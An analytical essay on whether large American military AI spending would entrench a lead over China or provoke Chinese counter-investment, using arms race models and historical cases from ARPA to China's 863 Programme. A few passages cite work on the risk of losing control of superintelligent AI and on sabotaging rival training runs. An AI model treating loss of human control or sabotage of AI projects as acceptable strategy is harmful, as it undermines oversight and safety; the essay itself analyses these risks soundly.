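The firms in these examples want the lead equally, but China and the United States may not. Vickers (1985) allows for such differences in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis that covers his joint work with Christopher Harris. In his model, two players take turns spending money to move towards a finishing line. Who gives up depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is, how efficiently it turns spending into progress, and how far it has to go. Once one player is far enough ahead on all four combined, the other gives up, and the leader can proceed as if it had no rival.

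A player that starts behind can still win if it values the prize more than its rival does. In an example from Vickers, progress rises less than in proportion to spending. If it rises with the square root of spending and both players are equally patient, a player that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can start almost twice as far from it and still make the rival quit (the square root of four is two). If Chinese leaders see AI as a matter of national survival while Americans see it mainly as a source of growth, an American lead of half a year may not be much of an advantage.

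In some positions where neither side is safely ahead, whichever side moves first wins by spending enough to get safely ahead. This could support an argument for large, concentrated spending, but the range of such positions shrinks as the two sides react faster. The first move also has to be big enough, and adding two weeks to a six-month lead is unlikely to be.

Vickers and Harris also studied a race in which one player only wants to stop the other from winning. That player has an advantage. They had in mind a monopolist that wants to keep a newcomer out of its market, but a government might feel the same way about a rival's bid for military dominance. It would then keep competing even after it had lost hope of being first.

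Vickers modeled a contest that resembles a tug-of-war, in which progress depends partly on luck. Both players compete hard while they are close. Once one gets ahead, both reduce their effort sharply, but neither stops completely until the contest is over. This seems closer to how two large countries would compete than the sudden surrender in the basic patent race.

AI departs from the patent race model in a more basic way, because coming second is still valuable. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that the race is unprofitable if two competitors stay in it, and point out that otherwise no head start can drive the follower out. A Chinese model half a year behind the best American one can still run a factory or find flaws in a rival's software. An army with the second-best targeting system is also better off than one with none. Firms earn money by selling such models, and the government gets some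 of the military benefit even if it never takes the lead.

The AI contest is also more like an open-ended series of patent races than a single race, because each model is a step towards the next. In Vickers's model of such a series, fierce competition for customers tends to make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition lets the two firms take turns in the lead. It is hard to say which pattern fits two countries whose markets are partly closed to each other.

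The patent race model fits best if AI leads to a single system that settles the contest for good. But such a system would be an enormous prize, and a large prize is one reason a close follower keeps competing.

### Does American spending make Chinese spending more worthwhile?

Economists call two firms' actions strategic substitutes if a more aggressive move by one reduces the other's gain from extra effort, so that the other does less. If the move raises that gain, the actions are strategic complements and the other does more. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) introduced the terms. The rival's response depends on its return on the next dollar. An American programme could leave China worse off overall and still make China's next data centre a better investment.

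Some features of AI give each country a reason to spend less when the other spends more. American spending raises the cost of chips and engineers, so the same Chinese budget buys less. If Chinese laboratories can copy American models through distillation, more American research also reduces their need to do their own, and they may prefer to wait.

Fear pushes a rival toward matching. If the United States builds a system that can find Chinese mobile missile launchers, a Chinese system that hides the launchers or finds American ones becomes more valuable. In this form of the security dilemma, American spending raises the return on Chinese spending. Shared knowledge can have the same effect, since published American research helps Chinese engineers get more from their own. This fits the finding of Moretti and colleagues that foreign public research encourages private research at home, while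 foreign companies' research doesn't.

Commercial models are therefore closer to strategic substitutes, where a rival gives way when the other side spends more, and weapons are closer to strategic complements, where the rival matches the spending. A dollar spent on a targeting system instead of a chatbot may do more for American forces, but China is also more likely to match it.

Bulow and colleagues argue that firms do best to underinvest in fixed costs when their actions are strategic complements, meaning that rivals answer aggressive competition in kind. A firm that has sunk money into a large plant will compete hard to use it, its rivals will do the same, and everyone will earn less. Earlier economists had recommended building more capacity than necessary to deter newcomers. The advice differs because they were considering rivals that had not yet entered the market, whereas an established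 competitor will adjust its effort instead of leaving. Government data centres are a fixed cost of this kind, and China has been in the AI market for years.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and a Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race has one equation for each country:

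dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | Arms of the leader and of the rival, here in billions of dollars a year |
| dx/dt, dy/dt | How fast each is changing |
| k, l | How strongly the leader reacts to the rival, and the rival to the leader |
| a, b | "Fatigue": how strongly each country's existing spending holds back further increases |
| g, h | "Grievance": each country's push to arm whatever the other does |

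A large new American programme, adopted for American reasons, raises g. Critics of the spending worry about the rival's reaction, which is l. Richardson assumed that l was positive, but a negative l can represent a rival that gives way.

When spending settles, dx/dt and dy/dt are both zero. Solving the two equations then gives:

x = (bg + kh) ÷ (ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah) ÷ (ab − kl)

The table shows what happens when the leader's own push, g, rises from 10 to 14. The other values stay at a = b = 0.5, k = 0.3 and h = 5, all invented for illustration. Each figure is rounded separately.

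| Rival's reaction, l | g | Leader's spending | Rival's spending | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (gives way) | 10 | 23.2 | 5.4 | +17.9 |
| | 14 | 30.4 | 3.9 | +26.4 |
| 0.3 (matches in part) | 10 | 40.6 | 34.4 | +6.2 |
| | 14 | 53.1 | 41.9 | +11.2 |
| 0.6 (more than matches) | 10 | 92.9 | 121.4 | −28.6 |
| | 14 | 121.4 | 155.7 | −34.3 |

When l = 0.3, the rival responds to the push by spending another 7.5, but the leader's margin still grows by 5. When l = 0.6, the rival starts ahead, and the same push leaves the leader further behind.

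If g rises by one, the leader's spending, x, eventually rises by b ÷ (ab − kl) and the rival's, y, by l ÷ (ab − kl). The gap therefore changes by (b − l) ÷ (ab − kl). The denominator must be positive for spending to settle, so the gap moves in the leader's favour only if b is greater than l, meaning that the rival's fatigue is stronger than its reaction. The rival eventually adds l/b dollars for every dollar the leader adds, which is 60 cents when l is 0.3 and $1.20 when l is 0.6.

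Partial matching makes a lead expensive. If the rival adds 60 cents for every dollar the leader spends, the leader has to spend $2.50 to widen the gap by one dollar (1 ÷ 0.4). At 90 cents, the leader has to spend $10.

A rival that more than matches the leader's push still takes time to do so. If the rates are yearly and l is 0.6, the push from 10 to 14 helps the leader at first, shrinking the rival's margin from 28.6 to 25.7 after about two years. The margin returns to 28.6 after eight and a half years, and from then on the leader is worse off than if it had done nothing. A supporter could reasonably say that eight years is a long time in AI, but the rates are invented, and a rival that reacted faster would end the leader's benefit sooner.

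When kl is greater than ab, spending never settles. In this example, that happens once l passes about 0.83. Both countries arm faster and faster, which Richardson thought could lead to war. It could also lead to bankruptcy, as the economist Ron Smith points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020).

### Why spending is not capability

A gap in dollars can differ from the gap in what armies or models can do. Smith stresses that spending is an input, and that countries differ in how much capability they get for it. If the rival gets twice as much for each dollar, through cheaper engineers or by copying, the leader gains only when b is greater than 2l. With b = 0.5 and l = 0.3, b is less than 2l (0.6), so a push that widened the gap in dollars would narrow the leader's advantage in capability, or in this case leave it further behind.

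In frontier models, the lead also depends more on the ratio of the two countries' compute than on the difference. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of the ratio adds a little over three months to the lead. If training compute rose in line with spending, raising the leader's spending from 40.6 to 53.1 would add about 38 days if the rival did not respond. If the rival raised its own spending from 34.4 to 41.9, the ratio would rise only from 1.18 to 1.27, and about 10 of the 38 days would remain. The rival would cancel almost three-quarters of the gain by adding only 60 cents for each dollar the leader added, because each dollar would be a larger proportional increase on its smaller base.

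The ratio also partly supports the optimists. If spending settles and the rival has some push of its own (h above zero), a rise in g always improves the leader's ratio, even when l is greater than b. With l = 0.6, the leader goes from 76 to 78 per cent of the rival's spending, although the gap in dollars grows. Whether the push worked depends on whether capability follows the difference in spending or the ratio. The difference probably matters more for drones and interceptors, which forces use up in large numbers, than for frontier models.

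### How far to trust the equations

Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which rose exponentially, as the equations allow. But many other things also produce exponential growth. A defence industry that lobbies successfully for a larger budget each year will produce it even without a foreign rival, and so will two countries arming against a third.

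Smith reports that later tests have found limited evidence for any stable equation of this kind in spending figures over time. India and Pakistan were among the better cases. Between 1962 and 1997, each country's spending showed signs of reacting steadily to the other's, but that pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. The results also change with the exchange rate, the measure of arms and the other factors that researchers include, so an analyst who tries enough versions can usually find one that supports what he already believed.

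This means that nobody can take l from an old arms race and apply it to AI, but it doesn't show that countries ignore one another. Before the First World War, for example, Britain had a policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two combined, which by definition meant reacting to other countries' fleets.

The equations may also not suit AI. Smith cites the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who argue that Richardson's approach breaks down when a new military technology has increasing returns, so that each extra dollar buys more than the last. The dominant country then becomes more dominant in that technology, and its rivals look for a different one. AI would have increasing returns if models did most of the work of building better models. In that case China might give way on frontier models and spend its money on missiles, cyberattacks or something else, and AI budgets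 alone would not show that response.

### Racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers at Oxford, models how a race to build the first very powerful AI affects safety. Each of several teams picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s finishes first. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

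Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − d, which is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will cut its safety and overtake if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e, so the leader must keep s at or below d/e to stay in front.

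With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.8. If the rival matches the leader's effort, the lead stays at 0.2, and if the contest also raises enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.25. Both sides of the dispute can therefore use this model. A larger lead gives the leader time to be careful, but if the rival matches the effort, the lead does not grow and each side may become more willing to take risks to stop the other.

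Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that danger tends to increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In the patent race, a leader that can watch its rival closely makes the rival quit. The outcomes differ because a firm in the patent race saves money by quitting, whereas Armstrong's teams spend nothing to stay in and can always gain speed by cutting safety. A government considering openness would need to know which situation it was in.

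The main reply is that safety and speed aren't always opposed. A commander won't use a drone that attacks his own trucks, so testing can help a country field a weapon sooner. The model also concerns an AI powerful enough to harm everyone, and faulty drone software usually can't do that. The model therefore has little bearing on most of the Pentagon's request, though it may apply to a very large, rushed training project.

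Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider the danger of losing control of AI together with two older dangers of arms races, that the rival overtakes and that the race ends in war. One reason they give for the danger of war is that AI is hard to assess, whereas planes and missiles can be counted. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is stronger, and each may expect to win. Like Qi, they worry that a government afraid for its nuclear forces might be quick to strike in a crisis, and they add that this could happen even if the fear was unfounded.

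James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, is less worried because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an AI far more capable than people. Others expect rivals to erase any lead through spying before it becomes dangerous. If they are right, racing is less likely to lead to war, but it also gives the leader less of an advantage.

### The Manhattan Trap

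In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the best people. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to build such AI are also reasons against it. A country would race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because it expected a decisive military advantage. But if rivals expect the same advantage, they have every reason to go to war to prevent it. A system that powerful would also be hard to control, and whoever did control it would be a danger to democracy.

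Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side prefers to race whatever the other does. For illustration, suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, a mutual race 4, racing alone 8, and holding back alone 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected value of restraint is 10p and that of racing is 8p + 4(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above two-thirds. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, racing would be better at every value of p, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

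A supporter of racing who thinks that engineers can control superintelligence, and that a rival would submit rather than fight, will value racing alone at much more than 8. Even someone who accepts the 8 may doubt that China would hold back two times in three, and would want inspections before relying on China's restraint.

The trap also applies only to people who make large claims for AI. An official who wants better maintenance schedules and a secure place to run commercial models isn't bidding for dominance, and Beijing has little reason to think otherwise. Spending is less dangerous when the claims made for it are more modest, but an official who makes modest claims can't also promise Congress a lasting lead.

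### Sabotage as a reply

China need not match American spending if it can damage what the money buys. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They expect a government that sees a rival close to superintelligence to sabotage the project, first by hacking its training runs and, if nothing else works, by bombing its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argue that rivals would stop a bid for dominance before it succeeded.

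Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, map the same choice in more detail. Each country in their model needs processors, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and can either build up its own supply or degrade its rival's. They cite Iran's use of drones against data centres as an example of degrading a rival's supply. Some supplies take longer to expand than others, so a country may have plenty of processors and no power to run them. Sabotage might also be faster than building, since a rival could cut a cable in one night but need years to build a power station.

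Clancy and Naugle have mapped the connections in their model but not yet quantified them, so it can't show how often sabotage would be the better choice. The obvious argument against sabotage is that the victim can retaliate. An attack on a data centre at an American military headquarters would be an attack on the American military, and a Chinese leader would have to fear superintelligence more than war with the United States to order it. Timing an attack may also be hard, because outsiders can see a building go up but can't easily see how good the model inside has become. A government may therefore wait too long or attack a project that was never close to superintelligence.

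Small, deniable hacking is more plausible than missile strikes. It would slow a project without giving the victim a clear reason for war. The attacker would probably gain only weeks or months, but that could be worthwhile if the lead is half a year.

One very large machine would advance the frontier more than the same chips spread among many companies, but it would also be the best target for sabotage. Guarding it, burying its cables and providing spare power would leave less money for compute.

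### Rivalry as an argument against regulation

A race can weaken safety rules without anyone deciding to take more risk. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes how officials and companies in the United States and China use the rivalry as a reason to avoid regulation. At a 2025 AI summit in Paris, for example, Vice President Vance warned that excessive rules could kill the industry. The following month, OpenAI and Google also cited foreign competition in their advice to the White House. When one country hurries, the other then has a reason to hurry too.

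Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that weaker rules make strategic sense only if the extra speed creates a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down a great deal, and the faster country ends up safer. He thinks all three are false.

His argument is strongest on whether a lead can last. He relies on a gap in test scores that fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Percentages of that kind are poor evidence, but Chinese models are only about half a year behind on better measures too. A country that gives up a safety rule to gain a few weeks may lose that advantage and still face the added risk.

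Abiri is less convincing on whether regulation slows companies. He draws on research into environmental rules, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness, and argues that clear rules can encourage investment. But a car maker has years to prepare for an emissions standard, whereas a test that held back every new American model for three months would use up half of a six-month lead, unless China did the same. A rule that made developers protect their models from theft might lengthen the lead. Both Abiri and his opponents tend to write as if all regulation had the same effect, when the effect depends on the rule.

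Rivalry also doesn't always lead to less regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. Rivalry was a reason for more regulation in China, where, according to another legal scholar whom Abiri cites, the government used tougher enforcement against internet platforms to push them towards AI and other core technologies.

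Military spending could weaken or strengthen AI regulation. It may strengthen the belief that AI is a race and so make rules look unpatriotic. But a department that buys billions of dollars of AI can require tests as a condition of the sale, without waiting for Congress.

### Evidence that would separate the models

The timing of spending changes is the most useful clue, since growth in both countries' spending fits almost every model. If China gives way, its spending should slow after the United States pulls ahead and pick up when the gap narrows. If China matches, its spending should do the opposite. If China mostly follows its own plans, its spending should keep to them whatever the United States does, including cutting back.

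The 2027 request offers an unusually good test of how China responds, because the Pentagon announced a huge increase in AI and drone spending and Congress has so far approved almost none of it. If Chinese programmes expand because of the announcement, Beijing is reacting to American intentions. If they expand only after the United States signs contracts, it is reacting to hardware. No change in either case would suggest a low l, at least for this kind of spending. An analyst would need to compare the new programmes with what China had already planned, and allow for its economic growth and its other rivals.

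The form of China's response matters as much as its size. If China hopes to leapfrog the United States, it would probably invest in unfamiliar methods and hide more of them. If it fears for its nuclear forces, it would probably buy decoys, quieter submarines and more launchers. Sabotage would show up in intrusion reports from American data centres but barely in Chinese budgets.

Rendall and colleagues believe that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. But the same observation can support the case for military funding, because American companies have already invested hundreds of billions of dollars in frontier AI. If that did not start a Chinese race to superintelligence, another $46 billion may not either. The critics' best answer is that military spending on targeting provokes a different reaction from private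 spending on chatbots. To support this, they need evidence that China responds more strongly to Pentagon spending than to the same amount spent by Google.

The main safety indicator is how long developers test a finished model before releasing it. If Armstrong and his colleagues are right, testing should get shorter when a rival comes close and longer when the leader pulls away. If testing gets shorter even as the American lead over China grows, competition between American companies is a more likely cause than competition with China, and extending the lead would do little to reverse the trend.

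## What happened after earlier American programmes

Most of China's response to the 2027 request is still to come, but rivals have had decades to respond to earlier American programmes. In most of these cases the American lead in computing lasted many years, although private companies deserve much of the credit. Rivals usually responded but seldom matched American spending. China responded most clearly to a project aimed at the Soviet Union.

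### Sputnik and the first AI laboratories

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The Eisenhower administration responded four months later by founding the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) to prevent another such surprise. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) includes Sputnik among the crises that shaped federal support for computing.

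The United States built more missiles than the Soviet threat justified. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a few intercontinental missiles. The United States still built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had as many land-based intercontinental missiles as the United States, so the American lead in numbers lasted less than ten years.

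ARPA's support for AI cost far less and had a more lasting effect. Private money had started the field. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College where AI took shape, and researchers from Bell Laboratories and IBM helped lead it. Around 1960, however, an internal IBM report strongly opposed broad support for AI. The Air Force and the Navy were funding research only on a small scale.

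In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who thought AI would be essential to advanced military command systems. According to the National Research Council, one project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA also built up centres at Carnegie Tech and Stanford. Allen Newell, a founder of the field, later said that support like this "had not been in our wildest imaginings". ARPA was paying for work that IBM had decided against, so it probably displaced little private research.

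The resulting lead lasted for more than 30 years. In 1994 the US Department of Commerce found in *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* that the United States led in nearly all aspects of AI and accounted for over 60 per cent of a world market worth about $900 million. The department gave defence funding most of the credit. It also found that Japan and Western Europe had overtaken the United States in some areas. Japanese companies, for example, led the world in fuzzy logic, an American invention for reasoning with imprecise categories such as "warm", and used it in camcorders and washing machines.

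ARPA's laboratories don't seem to have provoked a foreign programme in the 1960s. The sums were small, and most of the work looked like ordinary university research. Soviet scientists had AI projects of their own, and in 1967 one of their chess programs beat an American one in a match, but that work grew out of Soviet strength in mathematics.

### Military chips and Japanese memory

American companies invented the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip, in 1958 and 1959, largely with their own money. The first chips were too expensive for most civilian products, but the Air Force bought them for the Minuteman II missile's guidance computer, and NASA bought them for the Apollo spacecraft.

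The early American chip industry is the best historical example of military buying that drew in private investment. According to the economist John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), defence and space agencies bought the whole American output in 1962, worth $4 million, at an average of $50 a chip. By 1968 output had reached $312 million and the average price had fallen to $2.33. The government's share of purchases was down to 37 per cent, although its spending had risen to about $115 million. Large early orders let manufacturers learn to make chips cheaply, and civilian customers followed.

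The United States led the chip industry for about two decades before Japan caught up. From 1976 to 1980 the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a research project on advanced chips. It cost roughly 70 billion yen, of which the government paid about 40 per cent. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies sold most of the world's memory chips. Intel, which had released the first commercially successful memory chip of this type in 1970, stopped making them in 1985.

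Japanese officials acted because they were worried about IBM's next computers and foreign competition in their home market, not because they feared American weapons. Japan was an ally under American military protection. A rival can therefore erase a lead for purely commercial reasons, and American military restraint would not have stopped Japan.

The United States responded with a trade agreement in 1986 and a research consortium, SEMATECH, in 1987. Fourteen American chip companies joined, and the Pentagon paid half of the consortium's budget, about $100 million a year, until 1996. A Pentagon advisory panel had warned that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips.

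By 1993 American companies again had the largest share of world chip sales, and supporters of SEMATECH often credit the consortium. But American firms had also shifted from memory to the more profitable processors, South Korean firms were undercutting the Japanese in memory, and Japan's economy had slumped. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH's members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, more than the consortium's whole budget. Irwin and Klenow thought the members were saving money by sharing research that each had been doing separately. If so, the public money made research more efficient without increasing how much the country did.

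### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

In 1964, IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. It spent about $5 billion on the project, mostly its own money. The military had helped earlier by paying IBM to build computers for an air defence network in the 1950s. According to the National Research Council, the federal government also financed the development of most of the country's early digital computers.

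The Soviet Union had good designers and a fast machine, the BESM-6. But its factories made many kinds of computer that could not run each other's programs, and it was short of software. In the late 1960s the Soviet leadership decided to copy IBM's System/360 with its Eastern European allies. The copies would let them use the programs that IBM and its customers had already written. Sergei Lebedev, who designed the BESM-6, objected to giving up original work. The first copies went into production in 1972, about seven years after IBM began delivering the originals, and by then IBM was selling the next generation.

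The Soviet Union responded to the American lead in computers by copying American commercial designs. This was expensive and left it dependent on those designs, and the Soviet bloc remained behind until the Soviet Union collapsed. The copying fits the prediction that a rival which can copy will do less research of its own. In missile defence, however, where its own security was at stake, the Soviet Union competed more directly, and its military went on paying for original computers called Elbrus.

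Chinese AI developers, who can rent American chips and distill American models, have followed the American lead much more closely than Soviet engineers followed IBM. The Soviet engineers could obtain IBM's software, but they had to manufacture the processors, memory and disk drives themselves, and Western export controls kept them from buying the best equipment. The Soviet case is therefore a better guide to how long China might take to match American chips than to how long it might take to match American models.

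### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "Fifth Generation" computers that could reason and understand human language. It cost roughly $400 million. A year later DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which also aimed at machine intelligence.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces the American programme to several causes. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, computer designs and AI software were all ready for large advances. President Reagan was increasing the defence budget. Japan's Fifth Generation project then alarmed many members of Congress more than the Soviet Union did, and computer scientists found it useful for obtaining funding. Kahn would probably have wanted the programme even without the Japanese project, so only part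 of the American spending was a response to Japan. Analysts of China's budgets today also have to separate these motives, since scientists and officials everywhere can cite a foreign threat to get money for something they already wanted.

Kahn drew the plan as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make new kinds of computer possible, the computers would run AI software, and machine intelligence would emerge at the top. His director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for products it could picture, so he added three: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle management system for the Navy. The two approaches were hard to combine, because Kahn wanted to follow whatever research succeeded, while Cooper set deadlines as though DARPA could schedule inventions.

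According to accounts that Roland and Shiman obtained under freedom of information law, Strategic Computing cost $1,000,417,775.68 from 1983 to 1993. National Research Council figures indicate that the programme supplied about $435 million of the $1,046 million that the federal government spent on AI research between 1984 and 1988, or 42 per cent. About 60 per cent of the programme's money went to industry.

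DARPA did not achieve machine intelligence, and it cancelled both the Army vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The vehicle could not reliably interpret its camera images. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, worked for particular tasks but never became the general reasoning tool the plan required. One weak part could delay everything that depended on it. The programme's managers also changed often, and new ones kept replacing their predecessors' plans for joining the parts together.

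Other parts of the programme did well. They produced two planning systems that the Navy used. By late 1989 a speech recognition program could identify words from a thousand-word vocabulary with 94 per cent accuracy, whoever was speaking. DARPA also helped to show that computers with thousands of processors working in parallel were practical, when many engineers doubted it. Two companies it backed, Thinking Machines and Intel, came to control about two-thirds of the commercial market for such machines.

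That concentration caused problems. In 1993 congressional auditors found that DARPA had put too much into hardware while software remained primitive, and that it had not been involved in any major purchase of new machines from the two companies' rivals. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the following year. Roland and Shiman report a suspicion that DARPA's support had shielded the company from market pressure for too long.

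According to Roland and Shiman, the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering nevertheless grew during the decade. They credit Strategic Computing, SEMATECH, the chip and computer makers, Microsoft, and the film and games industry, which advanced computer graphics. They also note that some supporters of Strategic Computing thought Japan was on the wrong path anyway. Japan's Fifth Generation programme fell well short of its aims, and in 1992 the Japanese ministry offered its software free to anyone. The White House's *Information and Communication*, an official assessment of 1990 to 1994, puts the United States ahead or level in almost every field of information technology, with high-definition displays among the exceptions.

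There is little sign that Strategic Computing drew extra spending from Japan, which had set a ten-year plan and kept to it. Japan provoked the American programme, and the American lead grew afterwards, but the programme was responsible for only part of that growth. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of the history, that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with virtually no financial support. The web ran on networks that ARPA had pioneered two decades earlier, so military research still contributed. But DARPA initially left networking out of Strategic Computing, which suggests that even well-informed officials struggle to predict which technology will be most valuable.

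### Did one logistics tool repay it all?

Supporters of military AI research often cite the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART). After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States began moving a large force to Saudi Arabia. Military planners used DART to schedule the transport of people, vehicles, food and ammunition from Europe. Supporters usually claim that this single program repaid DARPA's whole investment in AI.

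The claim changes from one source to the next:

| Source | What DART is supposed to have repaid |
|---|---|
| Roland and Shiman | All AI spending during Strategic Computing |
| US Department of Commerce | All ARPA money for AI over 30 years |
| Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning* | All American government investment in AI over 30 years |
| Hedberg (2002) | All 30 years of DARPA's AI investment, within a few months |

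Tate, an AI planning researcher, cites the Commerce Department, but the department wrote only that DART had "reportedly" repaid ARPA's money. Roland and Shiman also hedge, writing "is said to". Hedberg attributes the claim to Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war. The National Research Council traces a similar statement to a report by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which paraphrased an unnamed former director of DARPA. All the versions may come from one remark by an official whose agency had funded the research.

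None of these sources gives a calculation, but DARPA spent about $735 million on AI research between 1984 and 1988 alone, according to National Research Council figures. DART would have had to save at least that much to cover those five years, and more to cover the other 25. The war cost about $61 billion, so a saving of $1 billion would have been less than 2 per cent of the total, which is possible for a tool that made a huge movement of troops and equipment more efficient.

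To show that DART saved money, an analyst would have to compare the actual deployment with what the planners could have done without it, and put a price on the difference. Getting a tank to Saudi Arabia a week sooner may be very valuable to a general without saving any money. The Commerce Department is more specific about another programme, which it says cut the time needed to plan an aircraft's cargo from about a week to about an hour, but it doesn't estimate the savings in dollars either.

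DART was clearly useful, and AI research contributed to it. *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994), from AAAI, the American association of AI researchers, credits that research with "major contributions", although AAAI was also advising ARPA on what to fund next. The claim that DART repaid decades of spending remains unproven, so it is a poor basis for a budget official to predict the return on a data centre.

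### Star Wars and China's 863 Programme

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. The Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, cost about $30 billion over the next decade. It financed research on lasers, sensors, interceptors and computing, but the United States never built the defence Reagan had proposed.

Reagan's missile defence project also took money from AI research. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, gave up $400 million and a programme on faster chips to keep missile defence out of the agency, according to Roland and Shiman. When Congress imposed automatic spending cuts in the mid-1980s, Reagan protected the missile shield, so the cuts fell more heavily on programmes such as Strategic Computing. A large military technology budget can therefore be bad for AI if another programme in it has a stronger sponsor.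 The AI data centres may now lose money to the Golden Dome missile shield in the same way.

The Soviet Union took the American proposal for a missile shield seriously. The physicist Pavel Podvig studied its response in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), using internal Soviet government papers. In 1985 Soviet leaders approved a large package of work on missile defence and space weapons, but much of it consisted of projects that the defence industry had already been promoting, so only part of it was a response to the American programme. Soviet experts later favoured cheaper countermeasures, such as ways of getting missiles past the shield. These could make the shield less valuable without the Soviet Union having to match the American budget.

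Western Europe responded as well, although it had no reason to fear an American attack. In 1985, France led the creation of EUREKA, a joint civilian research programme meant to stop Europe from falling behind in the technologies that Star Wars would fund.

Chinese accounts describe the 863 Programme as a response to both. On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, warning that other countries were starting large technology programmes and that China could not wait. Deng approved the idea two days later. The programme took its name from the year and month, and the government planned to spend 10 billion yuan on it, then about $3 billion. It covered biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials.

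The American missile shield was never built, but it helped to prompt a Chinese programme that ran for about 30 years. The programme's information technology budget funded a project on intelligent computers inspired by Japan's Fifth Generation. Chinese engineers soon turned to parallel machines instead, and their work led to the company now called Sugon, one of China's main makers of supercomputers.

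It is hard to say how much of this was a reply to the foreign programmes. Deng had made science and technology a national priority in the late 1970s, so China would have spent more on them in any case. The four scientists also had the same reason to cite foreign programmes as the American scientists who cited Japan. But Deng's quick decision suggests that the foreign programmes at least brought the spending forward, which is enough to count as counter-investment under the definition used here. China also reacted to an announcement, years before anyone knew whether the American technology would work, and spent most of the money on things other than missile defence. An analyst looking for China's reply to the 2027 request would therefore need to look well beyond its military AI budget.

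### What the cases can show

| Case | First mover | American lead afterwards | Rival's reply | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles after Sputnik | Soviet Union | Lost in numbers by about 1970 | Soviet build-up | Provocation |
| ARPA's AI laboratories | United States | Lasted over 30 years | None obvious | Entrenchment |
| Integrated circuits | United States | Lost in the 1980s, regained by 1993 | Commercial investment by Japan | Entrenchment, for about 20 years |
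| System/360 | IBM | Lasted until the Soviet collapse | Copying | Entrenchment, mostly by private money |
| Strategic Computing | Japan | Grew | Japan kept to its plan | Both |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | United States | No shield built | Soviet countermeasures, EUREKA and 863 | Provocation |

Sputnik, a foreign success, also provoked American spending. If we count ARPA's laboratories as part of the response, some of that spending produced a lead that lasted for decades.

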